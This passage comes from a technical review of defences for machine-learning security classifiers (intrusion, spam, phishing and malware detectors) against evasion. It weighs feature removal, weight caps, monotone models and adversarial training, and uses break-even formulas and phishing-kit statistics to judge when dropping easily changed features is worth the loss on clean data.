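Each extra feature with a nonzero weight adds a term to the sum, so a larger feature set can give this attacker more influence over the detector's output. In a real attack, however, the sum covers only the features that the attacker can change. Removing 50 features that a real attacker can't change would make the detector look more robust in the simulation without making real attacks any harder.

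In their work on the Perturb-ability Score, elShehaby and Matrawy make the same distinction. They aim to remove the features an attacker can change, not to reduce the total number of features. They cite an experiment by Sheatsley and colleagues in which changing just five randomly chosen features evaded detection half the time.

The 2026 study recommends a network with one hidden layer, about 30 features, and ReLU, a function that outputs zero for negative inputs. At ε = 0.5, attacks succeeded against it less than 30% of the time. They succeeded more than half the time against deeper ReLU networks that used all the features, even after adversarial training. The networks differed in depth, feature count and training method, so this comparison can't show how much the smaller feature set contributed.

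elShehaby and Matrawy also attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking. The zeros hide the direction that these attacks need to follow, but they don't make the detector's decisions any harder to reverse for an attacker who searches in another way. The study assumes full access to the model and its features, which its authors consider unrealistic for network intrusion detection.

### What near-perfect scores can hide

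Removing changeable features barely lowers detectors' scores on these datasets, either because the remaining features contain nearly all the useful information or because the datasets are too easy for a difference to appear. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, detectors scored at least 99.5% with all the features, with the 30 most predictive ones, or with only the hard-to-change ones. A large loss can appear on this dataset, as it did with the 12-feature networks, but the results may not show which features a detector would need on more varied traffic.

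Errors in the data make small differences even less reliable, because a few wrong labels could reverse the order of two detectors that differ by a few hundredths of a point. The original CSE-CIC-IDS2018 contained miscalculated features and mislabelled traffic, and both of elShehaby and Matrawy's studies used a version corrected by Liu, Engelen and colleagues. The case study behind those corrections also covered CICIDS2017, the dataset used at the University of the West of England.

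Detectors can also score well by learning shortcuts, patterns that separate the classes in one dataset but have little to do with attacks in general. Arp and colleagues warn that a model given network addresses may learn which address ranges the attacks used. To reduce this risk, elShehaby and Matrawy replaced each destination address with its geographic region. The region may still be a shortcut if most attacks in a dataset target the same few machines. In their MCFP experiments, they left addresses out and still found almost no loss, so this shortcut can't explain all their results.

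Matrawy acknowledges that intrusion datasets lack diversity, contain features that depend on one another, and leave it unclear which traffic is really malicious. He responds that the aim was to compare detectors with and without changeable features, not to evaluate the datasets. But if a hard-to-change feature predicted the labels only because of a flaw in the dataset, both detectors would score higher and the comparison would hide the value of the removed features.

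On UNSW-NB15, the support vector machine had the same precision (91.29%) and detection rate (99.97%) with only the hard-to-change features as with all the features. The other features evidently added nothing to that model, possibly because one strong signal among the hard-to-change features was enough to classify almost every case. Such a signal could be a real property of attacks or a product of how the researchers generated the traffic, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

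Small absolute losses can also be large relative to the original error. On UNSW-NB15, the random forest's miss rate doubled from 0.07% to 0.14% without its changeable features. Its false-alarm rate, calculated from the published figures, was about 1.2% either way. On a network where one flow in 1,000 is hostile, that would mean about 12 false alarms for every attack detected. An operator would need a much lower false-alarm rate, and F1 scores at a single threshold don't show how many attacks each version would still detect at that rate.

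A more informative experiment would train the full and reduced detectors on one network, test them on another, and compare their detection rates at the same low false-alarm rate. If the reduced detector still matched the full one, shortcuts specific to the first network would be a much less likely explanation for the match.

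## Is it better to drop changeable features or to limit their influence?

Limiting the influence of changeable features usually reduces detection on clean data less than dropping them does, but it often gives only partial protection. In one Android study, a detector that capped the weight of every feature caught almost as much ordinary malware as an uncapped one. An attacker had to change fifteen features instead of two to reduce detection by the same amount, but enough changes still defeated it. Methods with firmer guarantees lose more detection. In a study of Windows malware, a detector that no added content could fool caught 13 percentage points less malware than an ordinary one.

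### Two strong features or ten weak ones

The main objection to small feature sets is that when a detector relies on a few features, an attacker needs to change only those few. A hypothetical detector looks for ten signs of phishing, adds up the weights of the signs a page shows, and flags the page if the total exceeds 5. The table compares two sets of weights, each adding up to 10, on a phishing page that shows all ten signs.

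| Weights | Changes needed if the attacker can hide any sign | Changes needed if the attacker can't hide the first two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for each of the first two signs, 0.25 for each of the other eight | 2 | Evasion impossible |
| 1 for each of the ten signs | 5 | 5 |

With concentrated weights, hiding the two strong signs lowers the total from 10 to 2. With even weights, hiding two signs lowers it to 8, and the attacker needs five changes to get the page past the detector.

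The concentrated detector becomes more robust than the even one if its two strong signs are hard to change. Hiding the other eight lowers its total only to 8, so it still flags the page, while the even detector fails after five changes as before. Even weights therefore make sense for a defender who doesn't know which features attackers can change, or whose features are all easy to change. A defender who knows which features are hard to change should put the weight on those. Feature removal is the extreme case, in which every changeable feature has a weight of zero.

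### Swapping one feature for another

Small feature sets are even weaker if an attacker can replace one feature with another that serves the same purpose. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik) gives the example of a spammer who writes "cash" instead of "money", or changes a letter or two in a suspicious word. If the filter's feature set includes "money" but not its substitutes, the swap removes evidence of spam without adding any.

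The simulated spammer starts with the email they would ideally send and looks for the closest version that gets past the filter. They can send only a limited number of test messages, and they give up if the best version they find differs too much from the original. Swapping a word for an equivalent adds little or nothing to this difference, whereas in earlier models every changed word counted.

Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of classifier on two email collections and a set of internet advertisements, keeping between 5 and 1,000 of the most predictive features. On the Enron emails, the number of features that gave the lowest error tended to be larger under attack than without one. When much of the mail was malicious, evasion could account for most of the remaining error, and feature substitution could increase it.

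The experiment doesn't test dropping changeable features, because the researchers chose features by how well they predict and a spammer can change any word. It does suggest that a defender gains little by using fewer features when an attacker can change all of them.

An alternative to dropping interchangeable features is to merge them. An email filter then records only whether an email contains any word from a group such as "money" and "cash", so swapping one for the other doesn't change what the filter records. On the Enron emails, this method often did better than two earlier defences against attackers who adapt. It did relatively poorly on the other email collection, where even an ordinary classifier made few errors.

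### The case for fewer features

Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) argue in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* that smaller feature sets are safer. They trained logistic regressions with a penalty on the total size of the weights, which selects features during training by pushing the least useful weights to zero. They then calculated the smallest change that would reverse the model's decision.

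The effect of dropping features on robustness depended on how the attacker's change was measured. On images of handwritten sevens and nines, cutting the features from 784 to 10 reduced the smallest total change needed to fool the classifier, added up over all features, to about a third. But if the attacker could shift every feature a little, the shift needed in each was about ten times as large.

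Bao and colleagues prefer to measure the attacker's change relative to the number of features, because the same total change distorts a smaller input more. By that standard, the models with fewer features were safer on all three of their datasets. The table shows their security scores relative to that of the model with all features. The score averages the scaled changes over three kinds of attack.

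| Dataset | Features kept | Loss of accuracy | Security score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 of 784 | About 1.5% | About 2 times as high |
| Handwritten digits | 10 of 784 | About 4.5% | 5 times as high |
| Ransomware | 10 of 232 | About 6% | About 3.5 times as high |
| PDF malware | 10 of 114 | 0.3% | 1.7 times as high |

The scaled measure is a poor estimate of how much work a phisher or malware author has to do. Altering 3 of 10 features is less work than altering 30 of 784, even though it is a much larger share. The measure suits attackers who can change every feature at once, as they can with the pixels of an image.

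Bao and colleagues reply that larger relative changes make altered items look less like genuine ones, so a second detector could catch them more easily. They found that the statistical difference between altered and genuine items grew as the number of features fell. But an adapting attacker would try to evade the second detector too, and their paper cites research in which attackers defeated most such detectors by targeting them directly. When each change takes effort, the number of changes matters more, and Li and Vorobeychik's evidence is more relevant.

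### Choosing features for accuracy and evasion effort together

A defender who needs a small feature set can choose one that makes the classifier harder to evade. The method of Zhang and colleagues, introduced earlier, looks for the set with the highest sum of accuracy on clean data and λ times the effort needed for evasion. One version starts with no features. For each available feature, it trains a classifier with that feature added and then attacks the classifier. It keeps the feature that gives the highest sum and repeats until the set is large enough.

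This takes a lot of computation. Choosing 100 words from a list of 500 means evaluating 45,050 candidate sets, each several times on different parts of the data. However, the defender can do all of this before deploying the detector.

In the spam test, the researchers used about 75,000 emails and a list of 500 words. They set λ so that the detection rate on clean data would fall by at most 1%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They then compared their method with ordinary feature selection, using each to choose 100, 200, 300 or 400 words. The difference on clean data was not statistically significant. Under attack, their method was significantly better at every size, whether the spammer knew the filter exactly or had only trained a substitute filter on 500 emails.

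A spammer who knew the selected words could still evade the filter almost every time by changing up to 20 of them, even with only a stand-in for the filter to practise on. Zhang and colleagues treat every word as equally easy to change, so their method increases the number of changes needed but not the difficulty of each one.

The PDF test used 114 keywords that describe the objects in a file, and the attacker could add objects but not remove them. The gains were less certain here, and few of the differences were statistically significant against an attacker with full knowledge. The method was significantly better against an attacker with a stand-in detector when it used 23, 46 or 68 features and the attacker could add more than three keywords.

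The method improved the PDF detector mainly by choosing keywords that are more common in malicious files than in benign ones. An attacker who can only add objects can't lower the counts of these keywords to typical benign values. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a defender could look for such features directly, without simulating an attack on every candidate feature set.

### Capping every weight

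Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, keep the full feature set and limit how much any one feature can matter. They worked with Drebin, an Android malware detector that records which permissions, function calls, web addresses and similar items an app contains. Drebin gives each item a weight and adds up the weights. If an attacker changes K features, the score can fall by no more than the K largest weights combined, ignoring their signs:

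f(x) − f(x′) ≤ |w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎| ≤ K × max |w|

Capping the largest weight limits the damage from each feature an attacker changes. Demontis and colleagues trained the model in the usual way but kept every weight between a lower and an upper limit, which they chose by simulating attacks. Without large weights, the model has to rely on many features with moderate weights.

The tests used 10,000 features, 30,000 training apps and tens of thousands of test apps. At a 1% false-alarm rate on clean data, the capped detector caught only slightly less malware than ordinary Drebin. Against a simulated attacker who knew the model and could change the most useful features first, ordinary Drebin's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while the capped detector's fell to that level only after fifteen. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in size in ordinary Drebin and 0.5 in the capped version.

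Spreading the weight across features does not have to reduce detection on clean data. A third detector averaged 50 models, each trained on a random half of the features, and its largest weight was about 1. It had the highest detection rate on clean data, above 96%, but was less robust to the attack than the capped detector.

The simulated attacker could edit each feature independently, which makes fifteen changes look easier than they are. To hide a function call in a real app, the attacker has to encrypt the code that makes the call and decrypt it when the app runs. The encryption and decryption can add other suspicious calls, and one mistake can stop the app from working.

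Demontis and colleagues also tested a form of feature removal. They trained a capped detector that ignored an Android app's code and used only features from its manifest, which lists the app's permissions and components. An attacker can add permissions to the manifest but can't remove those the app needs. On clean data, this detector did significantly worse than the others. It also typically caught less malware than the capped detector with all features when a commercial tool had disguised the apps' code, even though the disguise left the manifest mostly intact. As with some of the phishing detectors that ignored the URL, the detector lost more from removing the features than it gained in protection.

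### Why even weights are not enough

Zhang and colleagues tested whether evenly distributed weights are a reliable sign of robustness. They trained 200 linear classifiers on small samples and found a correlation close to zero between the evenness of a classifier's weights and the number of changes needed to evade it.

The invented phishing detector suggests a reason. Suppose a page shows the first two signs but only five of the other eight. Its total under even weights is 7, so two changes bring it down to 5 and get it through, the same number as under concentrated weights. The number of changes needed depends on how far an item's score is above the threshold as well as on the weights. Demontis and colleagues set their caps by simulating attacks, so the two findings are compatible. But a defender can't assume that a detector is robust just because its weights are even.

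Caps also limit only the effect of each individual change, so an attacker can still combine many changes. Herzog and colleagues describe this as accumulation. If a detector adds up its evidence, an attacker can keep adding benign-looking features until they outweigh the malicious ones. Pierazzi and colleagues did this by moving code from benign apps into malware. For every malicious app, they found a version that evaded detection, even when the detector had capped weights.

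Demontis and colleagues found a similar limit in their tests. When they altered many of the malware's features to imitate benign apps, the malware ended up with almost the same feature values as those apps. They conclude that no training method can separate the two at that point, because the weakness is in the features themselves. The defender then needs features that are harder to change.

The method uses the same weight limits for all features with the same kind of influence because it can be difficult to judge which ones attackers can change. A defender who can judge this could allow larger weights for features that are harder to change. Lowering the limits on changeable features to zero would amount to removing them.

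### Detectors that additions cannot fool

A monotone detector's score never falls when a feature rises, so attackers cannot lower it by accumulating increases in many features. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues applied this idea to Windows programs in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), after sorting yes-or-no features by how attackers can change them.

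| What an attacker can easily do | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the feature on but not off | Importing a library function | Keep |
| Turn the feature off but not on | A digital signature from a trusted company | Keep, but record its absence |
| Change it either way | The internet addresses the program contacts | Drop |

How the signature is coded as a feature matters because anyone can strip a signature from a program, but a malware author can rarely get one from a company such as Microsoft. If the feature records that the signature is missing, the attacker can only turn it on, which can't lower the score. Incer and colleagues also replaced some features with coarser versions. For example, they recorded whether any packing tool had compressed or disguised a program, but not which tool, because switching tools is easy.

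The method cuts the original 200,000 features to about 100,000 and also constrains how the detector uses those that remain.

The researchers trained on scans made before each of five dates in 2013 and 2014 and tested on the 40,000 that followed. On average, the ordinary detector with all features caught 74.6% of malware at a 0.9% false-alarm rate, while the monotone detector with the reduced set caught 61.9% at 1.0%. The loss in detection ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on the period.

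This comparison changes the features and the model together, so we can't tell which change caused the loss. Gimenez and colleagues measured the two changes separately in the Windows study described earlier, and in that study, at least, most of the loss came from the monotonicity constraint. With gradient-boosted trees, cutting the features to 40 lowered the AUC by about 5 points, and making the model monotone lowered it by another 16.

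Some of the ordinary detector's advantage was short-lived. Incer and colleagues tested older models without retraining them. For models trained up to March and July 2013, the gap in detection shrank to two or three points by June 2014, although the monotone models raised more false alarms. The monotone model trained up to November 2013 still trailed by 11 points. Retraining helps both kinds of detector, but some of what an ordinary detector learns from easily changed features may soon go out of date.

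In the Android tests by Herzog and colleagues, attackers could insert up to 100 pieces of code into each malicious app, chosen from 33,280 pieces taken from benign apps, but they never got past a monotone detector. The older monotone detectors performed worse on clean data partly because they used a fixed list of 10,000 features, which covered only about 27% of the text strings extracted from a typical app in the test period.

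Microsoft has described malware models based on the work of Incer and colleagues. As with other monotone detectors, an attacker can still evade them by removing malicious features.

### Using an ordinary and a monotone detector together

Incer and colleagues recovered most of the lost detection by running both detectors and flagging a program if either one flagged it. The maximum rule for combining HTML and visual classifiers of phishing pages works on the same principle. Each detector needs a stricter threshold than it would alone to keep the combined false-alarm rate near 1%.

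| Detector | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone part | 0.56% | 56% |
| Ordinary part | 0.79% | 69% |
| Both together | 1.10% | 73% |
| Ordinary detector alone | About 1% | 74% |

On clean data, the combination caught almost as much malware as the ordinary detector alone. Against an attacker who adds content, it still caught at least the 56% that the monotone part flagged. The other 17% depended on the ordinary part, which an attacker might evade.

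The combination loses little accuracy when attackers don't try to evade the detector, but it doesn't improve the worst case. If every attacker adapts, the defender would do better to use the whole false-alarm allowance on the monotone detector, which had a detection rate of about 62% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

### Limiting the influence of cheap features as a group

The number of changeable features matters less if the defender limits their combined influence. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) defines such a limit, under which an attacker who changes all of these features together can't lower an item's score by more than a fixed amount.

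Suppose a positive score means malicious and a score of 2.2 corresponds to a 90% probability that an item is malicious. If the easily changed features together can lower the score by at most 2.2, an attacker who changes only those features can't hide any item the detector originally rated more than 90% likely to be malicious. Items that originally scored between 0 and 2.2 may still get through.

The defender can adjust the limit on how much changes to the changeable features can lower the score. A very high limit leaves the detector unconstrained. With a limit of zero, no change to these features can lower the score. No change can raise it either, because reversing that change would lower it, so a limit of zero is the same as removing the features. Between these extremes, changeable features can help with borderline items but can't overturn a confident detection.

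Limiting the influence of easily changed features addresses the weakness in the phishing detectors tested by Allagan and colleagues, where good values in a few of these features could outweigh bad values in features such as domain age. But like removal, it depends on a correct list of easily changed features. If an attacker finds an easy way to change a feature that isn't on the list, the limit doesn't apply to that feature.

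The paper also uses monotonicity to raise the cost of evasion. For instance, a detector of malicious social media accounts can treat more followers only as a sign of legitimacy. To evade detection through that feature, an attacker then has to obtain more followers, which costs money.

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) proposes requiring only that a malicious file stay flagged after an attacker inserts content into a chosen number of branches of the file's structure. A monotone detector's rule also covers harmless files, so adding a harmless page to one can't make it look safer. The narrower requirement leaves the detector freer to learn from benign content. But allowing changes to more branches makes some altered malware look more like benign files, which can increase false alarms.

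### Training against an attacker who responds

Adversarial training attacks the detector during training so that it learns how much to rely on each feature. In each round of Li and Vorobeychik's second method, a program attacks the current spam filter, adds any new attacks to a list, and calculates feature weights that work better against the whole list. It stops when it finds no new attacks. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers grouped the malicious messages into 100 clusters and simulated one attacker for each.

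The calculation can treat some features as harder for attackers to change than others, and it penalises large weights so that the filter doesn't use more features than it needs. On all three datasets, the method made fewer errors under attack than an ordinary classifier, the merged-feature method and two earlier defences. The trained filter used more features when the simulated attackers could send more test messages, at least where all the features were words that attackers could change.

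Training could make the opposite choice under different assumptions about how hard each feature is to change. In the earlier example with a changeable signal m and a hard-to-change signal r, a decision tree trained on clean data would split on m, but one trained against attackers who all change m would split on r. If only some attackers could change m, the best tree might use both. Training with realistic assumptions can thus remove features where that is best, without requiring removal everywhere.

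The simulation is difficult to get right because a detector trained against one attack can fail against another, as Hidost did in the PDF tests. Removing a feature avoids this problem, as long as changing that feature doesn't affect the remaining ones.

### Comparing the defences with removal

The next table puts the measured results side by side. It includes earlier results for removal and for retraining on simulated attacks.

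| Defence and data | Performance on clean data | Performance under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, PDF malware (Tong and colleagues) | Misses 11% of malware at 4% false alarms | Withstands the main attack on 100% of files, up from 16% |
| Removal, network traffic (elShehaby and Matrawy) | F1 falls by at most 0.3 points | Attack success falls from as much as 59.7% to 0% |
| Joint selection, spam (Zhang and colleagues) | No significant loss compared with ordinary selection | More word changes needed, but 20 can be enough |
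| Capped weights, Android malware (Demontis and colleagues) | Slightly lower detection | 15 changes instead of 2 to cut detection to 60% |
| Monotone detector with fewer features, Windows malware (Incer and colleagues) | Detection falls from 74.6% to 61.9% | Added content can't hide malware it detects |
| Monotone and ordinary detectors together, Windows malware (Incer and colleagues) | Detection falls from 74% to 73% | 56% of malware stays detected whatever attackers add |
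| Monotone detector, Android malware (Herzog and colleagues) | F1 falls from 48.1% to 38.4% | None of five additive attacks succeeds |
| Retraining with conserved features fixed, PDF malware (Tong and colleagues) | AUC stays above 99.9% | Withstands the main attack on 87% of files, up from 16% |

The rows can't be ranked against one another. Attackers of the capped detector could add features and remove some, while attackers of the monotone detectors could only add them. Some studies measure robustness by how many changes an attacker needs, and others by how many items evade detection. The results without an attack also use different measures and false-alarm rates, and Android apps from Google Play are harder to classify than the PDF collections.

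Comparisons within a single study are more informative, but their results differ. On PDF files, Tong and colleagues got a much better detector by keeping all the features and retraining than by removing most of them, although removal did slightly better against the main attack. In the Android study, capping the weights preserved more detection than discarding the code features. On network traffic, however, removal stopped two attacks completely, while a few attempts still succeeded against adversarial training. Removal did best there because the remaining features could detect the attacks almost as well on their own, whereas the reduced PDF and Android detectors had lost evidence that their remaining features could not replace.

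## When is the loss on clean data worth paying?

Dropping features that attackers can easily change improves a detector overall only if enough attackers would otherwise exploit them. In the earlier example with one reliable signal and one that is easy to fake, the threshold is about 14% of attackers. For the phishing detectors trained on δPhish, it is at least 30%, and much higher if false alarms do a lot of harm. Most phishing kits include some way of avoiding detection, but they usually hide the page from scanners, which dropping features doesn't prevent.

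### One phishing page in a thousand

On δPhish, ignoring the URL lowered the random forest's detection rate from 97% to 94% and raised its false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.6%. The table shows what those rates would mean for a million pages, 1,000 of them phishing.

| | All 57 features | HTML features only |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages caught | 970 | 940 |
| Phishing pages missed | 30 | 60 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 6,000 |
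| Share of flagged pages that are phishing | 49% | 14% |

The HTML-only detector misses twice as many phishing pages as the full detector, but its additional false alarms are the bigger problem for most operators. An analyst who checks every flagged page would find that about half are phishing with the full detector and about one in seven with the HTML-only one.

These counts are rough. Based on the standard deviations that Apruzzese and colleagues report across 50 runs, the full detector catches 963 to 977 pages and raises 0 to 2,100 false alarms, while the HTML-only detector catches 924 to 956 pages and raises 3,500 to 8,500 false alarms. Each run tested only about 1,100 benign pages, so the full detector's false-alarm rate comes from about one false alarm per run. The HTML-only detector is clearly worse, but the true ratio could easily be four or twelve instead of six. All 50 runs also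 drew on the same 5,511 benign pages, so the ranges don't reflect how much pages might differ on another network.

### The break-even share

Let L be the performance that a detector loses on clean data when the defender drops the changeable features, and G the performance it gains when every attacker changes them. If a share a of attackers change those features, the average loss is (1 − a) × L and the average gain is a × G. The two are equal when

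a = L / (L + G)

In the two-signal example, the full detector follows the fakeable signal and is 97% accurate on clean data. The restricted detector follows the reliable signal and is 90% accurate, so L is 7 points. If every attacker fakes the first signal, the full detector misses all the malicious items but still labels 97% of the benign ones correctly, which makes its accuracy 48.5% because half of the items are malicious. The restricted detector stays at 90%, so G is 41.5 points. The break-even share of adapting attackers is 7 / 48.5, or about 14%. The full detector is more accurate than the restricted one when 10% of attackers adapt, at 92%, but less accurate when 20% do, at 87%.

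On δPhish, the gain was much smaller. When phishers changed both the address and the page, the full forest caught 77% and the HTML-only forest caught 84%. With a loss of 3 points on clean data and a gain of 7 under attack, the break-even share is 30%, even if false alarms are ignored. This estimate is approximate because the attack tests used only 100 pages that the best detector had already caught. When phishers changed only the page, the HTML-only forest did worse than the full one, so removing the address features would not help at any share of such attacks.

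### What misses and false alarms cost

Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which few operators would accept. A more general formula uses detection rates for L and G and adds a term for false alarms:

a = (L + K) / (L + G)

K expresses the extra false alarms as an equivalent loss of detection. It is the rise in the false-alarm rate, multiplied by the number of benign items per malicious item and divided by the number of false alarms that do as much harm as one miss. In the two-signal example, L is 7 points, G is 90 points and the false-alarm rate rises by 7 points. If there are as many benign items as malicious ones and a false alarm does as much harm as a miss, K is also 7 points, and the formula gives 14 / 97, the same 14% as before.

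| A miss is as bad as | Break-even share, two-signal example | Break-even share, δPhish with 1 phishing page in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 false alarms | 43% | Never |
| 1 false alarm | 14% | Never |
| 10 false alarms | 8% | Never |
| 100 false alarms | 7% | 80% |
| 500 false alarms | 7% | 40% |
| 1,000 false alarms | 7% | 35% |

"Never" means that removal does more harm than good even if every attacker adapts. On δPhish, if every attacker adapted, removal would catch 70 more phishing pages per million but raise about 5,000 more false alarms. That would be worthwhile only to a defender who considers one missed phishing page worse than 71 false alarms.

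An operator could instead raise the HTML-only detector's threshold until its false-alarm rate matched the full detector's. K would then be zero, but L would grow, and the published rates don't show by how much.

Operators seem to weigh false alarms heavily. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, explain that companies tune their phishing detectors to keep false alarms low and accept many misses as a result. A miss also does little harm if the user recognises the page as phishing. In their study of 126 people who did not know it was about phishing, some pages that had evaded a commercial detector fooled nearly everyone, but most people easily recognised other such pages. The average harm from a miss therefore depends on how convincing the missed pages are.

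### How many attackers adapt?

There is little evidence that criminals use the method of most academic attacks, which is to calculate the change that would most reduce a detector's score. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case of attackers doing this. elShehaby and Matrawy likewise regard simple, blind changes as the practical threat to network intrusion detectors. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning and gives reasons to discount some, for example that academics carried them out and it is unclear who else would want to.

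But attackers can adapt without such calculations. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the teams that finished first and third relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners needed fewer queries than the third-placed team (320 compared with 608), but they were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first. An attacker in a hurry may therefore prefer the third-placed team's method, even though it takes more queries.

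Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues also examined a commercial phishing detector that compares pages with those of known brands. In July 2022, it gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data, and some of the others used tricks phishers have known for decades. The researchers attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. If so, much of what an operator sees as evasion may be ordinary change on the web, though a phisher who redesigns a page to avoid detection could also produce one unlike the training data.

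Phishing kits provide more direct evidence of what phishers intend. Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues analysed 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023 in *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026). *PhishParrot* (2025) cites two earlier counts of cloaking, one in kits and one in live phishing sites. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, studied phishing emails that employees of five companies reported in 2024 after the emails got past all the companies' filters.

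| What the phishers did | Where | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any evasion at all | 1,300 kits | 78% |
| Blocked visitors by internet address | 1,300 kits | 46% |
| Moved the page to a random folder | 1,300 kits | 11% |
| Any cloaking | 2,933 kits | 97% |
| Any cloaking | 112,005 live sites, 2018–2019 | Rose from 23% to 34% |
| Put a Cloudflare bot check in front of the page | Reported emails leading to fake login pages | 74% |
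| Slightly shifted the page's colours | Reported emails leading to fake login pages | About 7% |

The high figures are for hiding the page from scanners (cloaking), a kind of adaptation the break-even formula doesn't count. Ignoring some of the page's features doesn't help if the scanner sees only an error message or a harmless page. In tests reported in *PhishLumos* (2025), Phishpedia's F1 score fell to 0.02 when scanners could not reach the phishing content, and VisualPhishNet's fell to zero. Ignoring the URL makes this problem worse, because the URL is one of the few things a scanner can still read. *PhishLumos* instead treats cloaking as evidence. For example, it flags a suspicious URL that redirects scanners to a brand's official site.

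Far fewer phishers change features that a detector might drop. The closest examples in the table are the random folders and the shifted colours, at 11% and about 7%. Even the random folders are a doubtful example, because phishers use them to get around lists of known phishing addresses. The code that Ousat and colleagues reproduce adds a 32-character folder name, which would make a detector that measures URL length more likely to flag the page.

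Neither figure is a good estimate of the share of all phishing. Ousat and colleagues count each kit once, whether phishers used it for one page or thousands, and they warn that the most sophisticated kits may have escaped collection. The email figure is biased upward because the emails had already evaded the filters. Suppose that 5% of phishing pages are adapted and that a filter catches 97% of ordinary pages but only 77% of adapted ones. Adapted pages would then make up 29% of those that got through, almost six times their true share.

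Phishing written by AI could raise the share, but there is no good measurement of this yet. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes AI-written messages that lack the familiar warning signs, though the claim comes from a security company promoting its own alternative. In laboratory tests, *PhishGen* used language models to generate tens of thousands of phishing websites. If phishers do the same, each page could have new code and wording, even if nobody is trying to evade a particular detector. Features that depend on phishers reusing old code would then lose value, and those that are easy to change would be most at risk.

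### The share depends on the detector

An attacker has a reason to change a feature only if a detector uses it. On the 100 δPhish pages in the attack tests, both forests missed 5% before any changes. Changing the address and the page raised this to 23% for the full forest and 16% for the HTML-only one, so a phisher who adapted was more than four times as likely to get past the full forest and about three times as likely to get past the HTML-only one. Yuan and colleagues found with real evasive pages that evasion can also make a page less convincing, but losing about a quarter of the victims would not cancel an advantage of that size.

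A defender therefore can't treat the share of attackers who adapt as fixed. In the two-signal example, the full detector is better when 5% of attackers adapt. But it catches 97% of those who don't adapt and none of those who do, so attackers who haven't adapted have a strong reason to. Once more than 14% adapt, the restricted detector is better. If the defender switches to it, attackers no longer gain from faking the signal and may stop, and the signal would then look reliable again only because no detector was using it.

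It is uncertain how quickly attackers copy one another. Of the 1,300 kits, 126 contained an identical set of evasion files, so a trick can spread to many phishers once someone packages it. But Ousat and colleagues found no major change in the kits' evasion methods over the years, and more than a fifth of the kits had none. Many phishers evidently catch enough victims without adapting.

Current tampering rates are least informative for new detectors. If existing detectors ignore a feature, a low rate of tampering with it is weak evidence of how often attackers would change it once a popular browser began to rely on it.

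### Clean data may contain old evasion

Clean test data can include changes made to evade earlier detectors. A phishing page collected last year may already have a disguised logo or an aged domain. The benefit of ignoring easily changed features then offsets part of the measured loss on clean data, making it smaller than it would be if no attacker had ever adapted.

Suppose that, in the two-signal example, 10% of the malicious items in the test data already have the fakeable signal set to benign. The full detector's measured accuracy falls from 97% to about 92%, so dropping the signal appears to lose only 2 points of clean accuracy instead of 7. The break-even share falls to 5% of the attackers who have not yet adapted. Adding the 10% who already have brings the total back to 14% of all attackers. An operator who compared the 5% figure with the share of all attackers who adapt would count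 the old evasion twice and drop the feature too soon.

Public data can also contain too little evasion. Researchers usually collect phishing pages that somebody has found and reported, so pages that are hard to detect are under-represented. The two biases work in opposite directions, and a dataset seldom includes enough information to correct for either.

### Do hard-to-change features age better?

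Features also become less useful over time, so dropping them can sacrifice less accuracy. If the fakeable signal's accuracy fell from 97% to 93.5%, the clean loss would be 3.5 points and the break-even share 7.5%. In the Windows malware study, the ordinary models' lead over the monotone ones similarly shrank with age in two of three cases. A test on data from the same period as the training data can therefore overstate how much accuracy a defender would lose later.

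Slow features can also become less useful over time. Research from 2009 cited by Boulila and colleagues found that phishers sent most of their messages around the time their websites appeared, and many security products came to treat new domains as suspicious. In the 2024 data, the median phishing message arrived 24 days after the domain's registration. This delay makes domain age a weaker signal, but it is still useful because 420 of the 522 domains were no more than 90 days old, and several security companies still class domains younger than that as new.

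Conversely, a feature that is easy to change can remain useful if attackers see no need to change it. Of the emails that led to copies of the companies' own login pages, 30% reached pages that loaded the logo or background image from the real company's servers. The company can use those requests to find the fake page. Phishers could avoid this by copying the images, but many don't. Attackers also still reuse code. Ousat and colleagues found that 21% of the kits they studied were structurally identical to others, although the kits' appearance and page code differed.

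Features that are hard to change don't always stay useful longer. An easily changed feature is most likely to lose its value soon after detectors start using it to catch attackers, while a hard-to-change feature loses its value as attackers learn to plan ahead or the web changes. A defender can check this by training on older data, testing on newer data and comparing how quickly the full and restricted detectors get worse.

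### Running both detectors

A defender who doesn't know how many attackers will adapt can run the full and restricted detectors together and flag a page if either one does. On δPhish, the pair would catch at least 970 of the 1,000 phishing pages if nobody adapted and at least 840 if everybody changed both the address and the page. This avoids the loss of detection on clean data, but the pair would still raise between 6,000 and 7,000 false alarms per million pages, depending on how often the two detectors wrongly flag the same page.

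If a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms, switching to the HTML-only detector is worthwhile when at least 40% of phishers adapt. Running both detectors becomes worthwhile at a lower share, at most 17%. If a miss is as bad as only 50 false alarms, the benefit of running both is uncertain because it depends on how many phishing pages each detector catches that the other misses.

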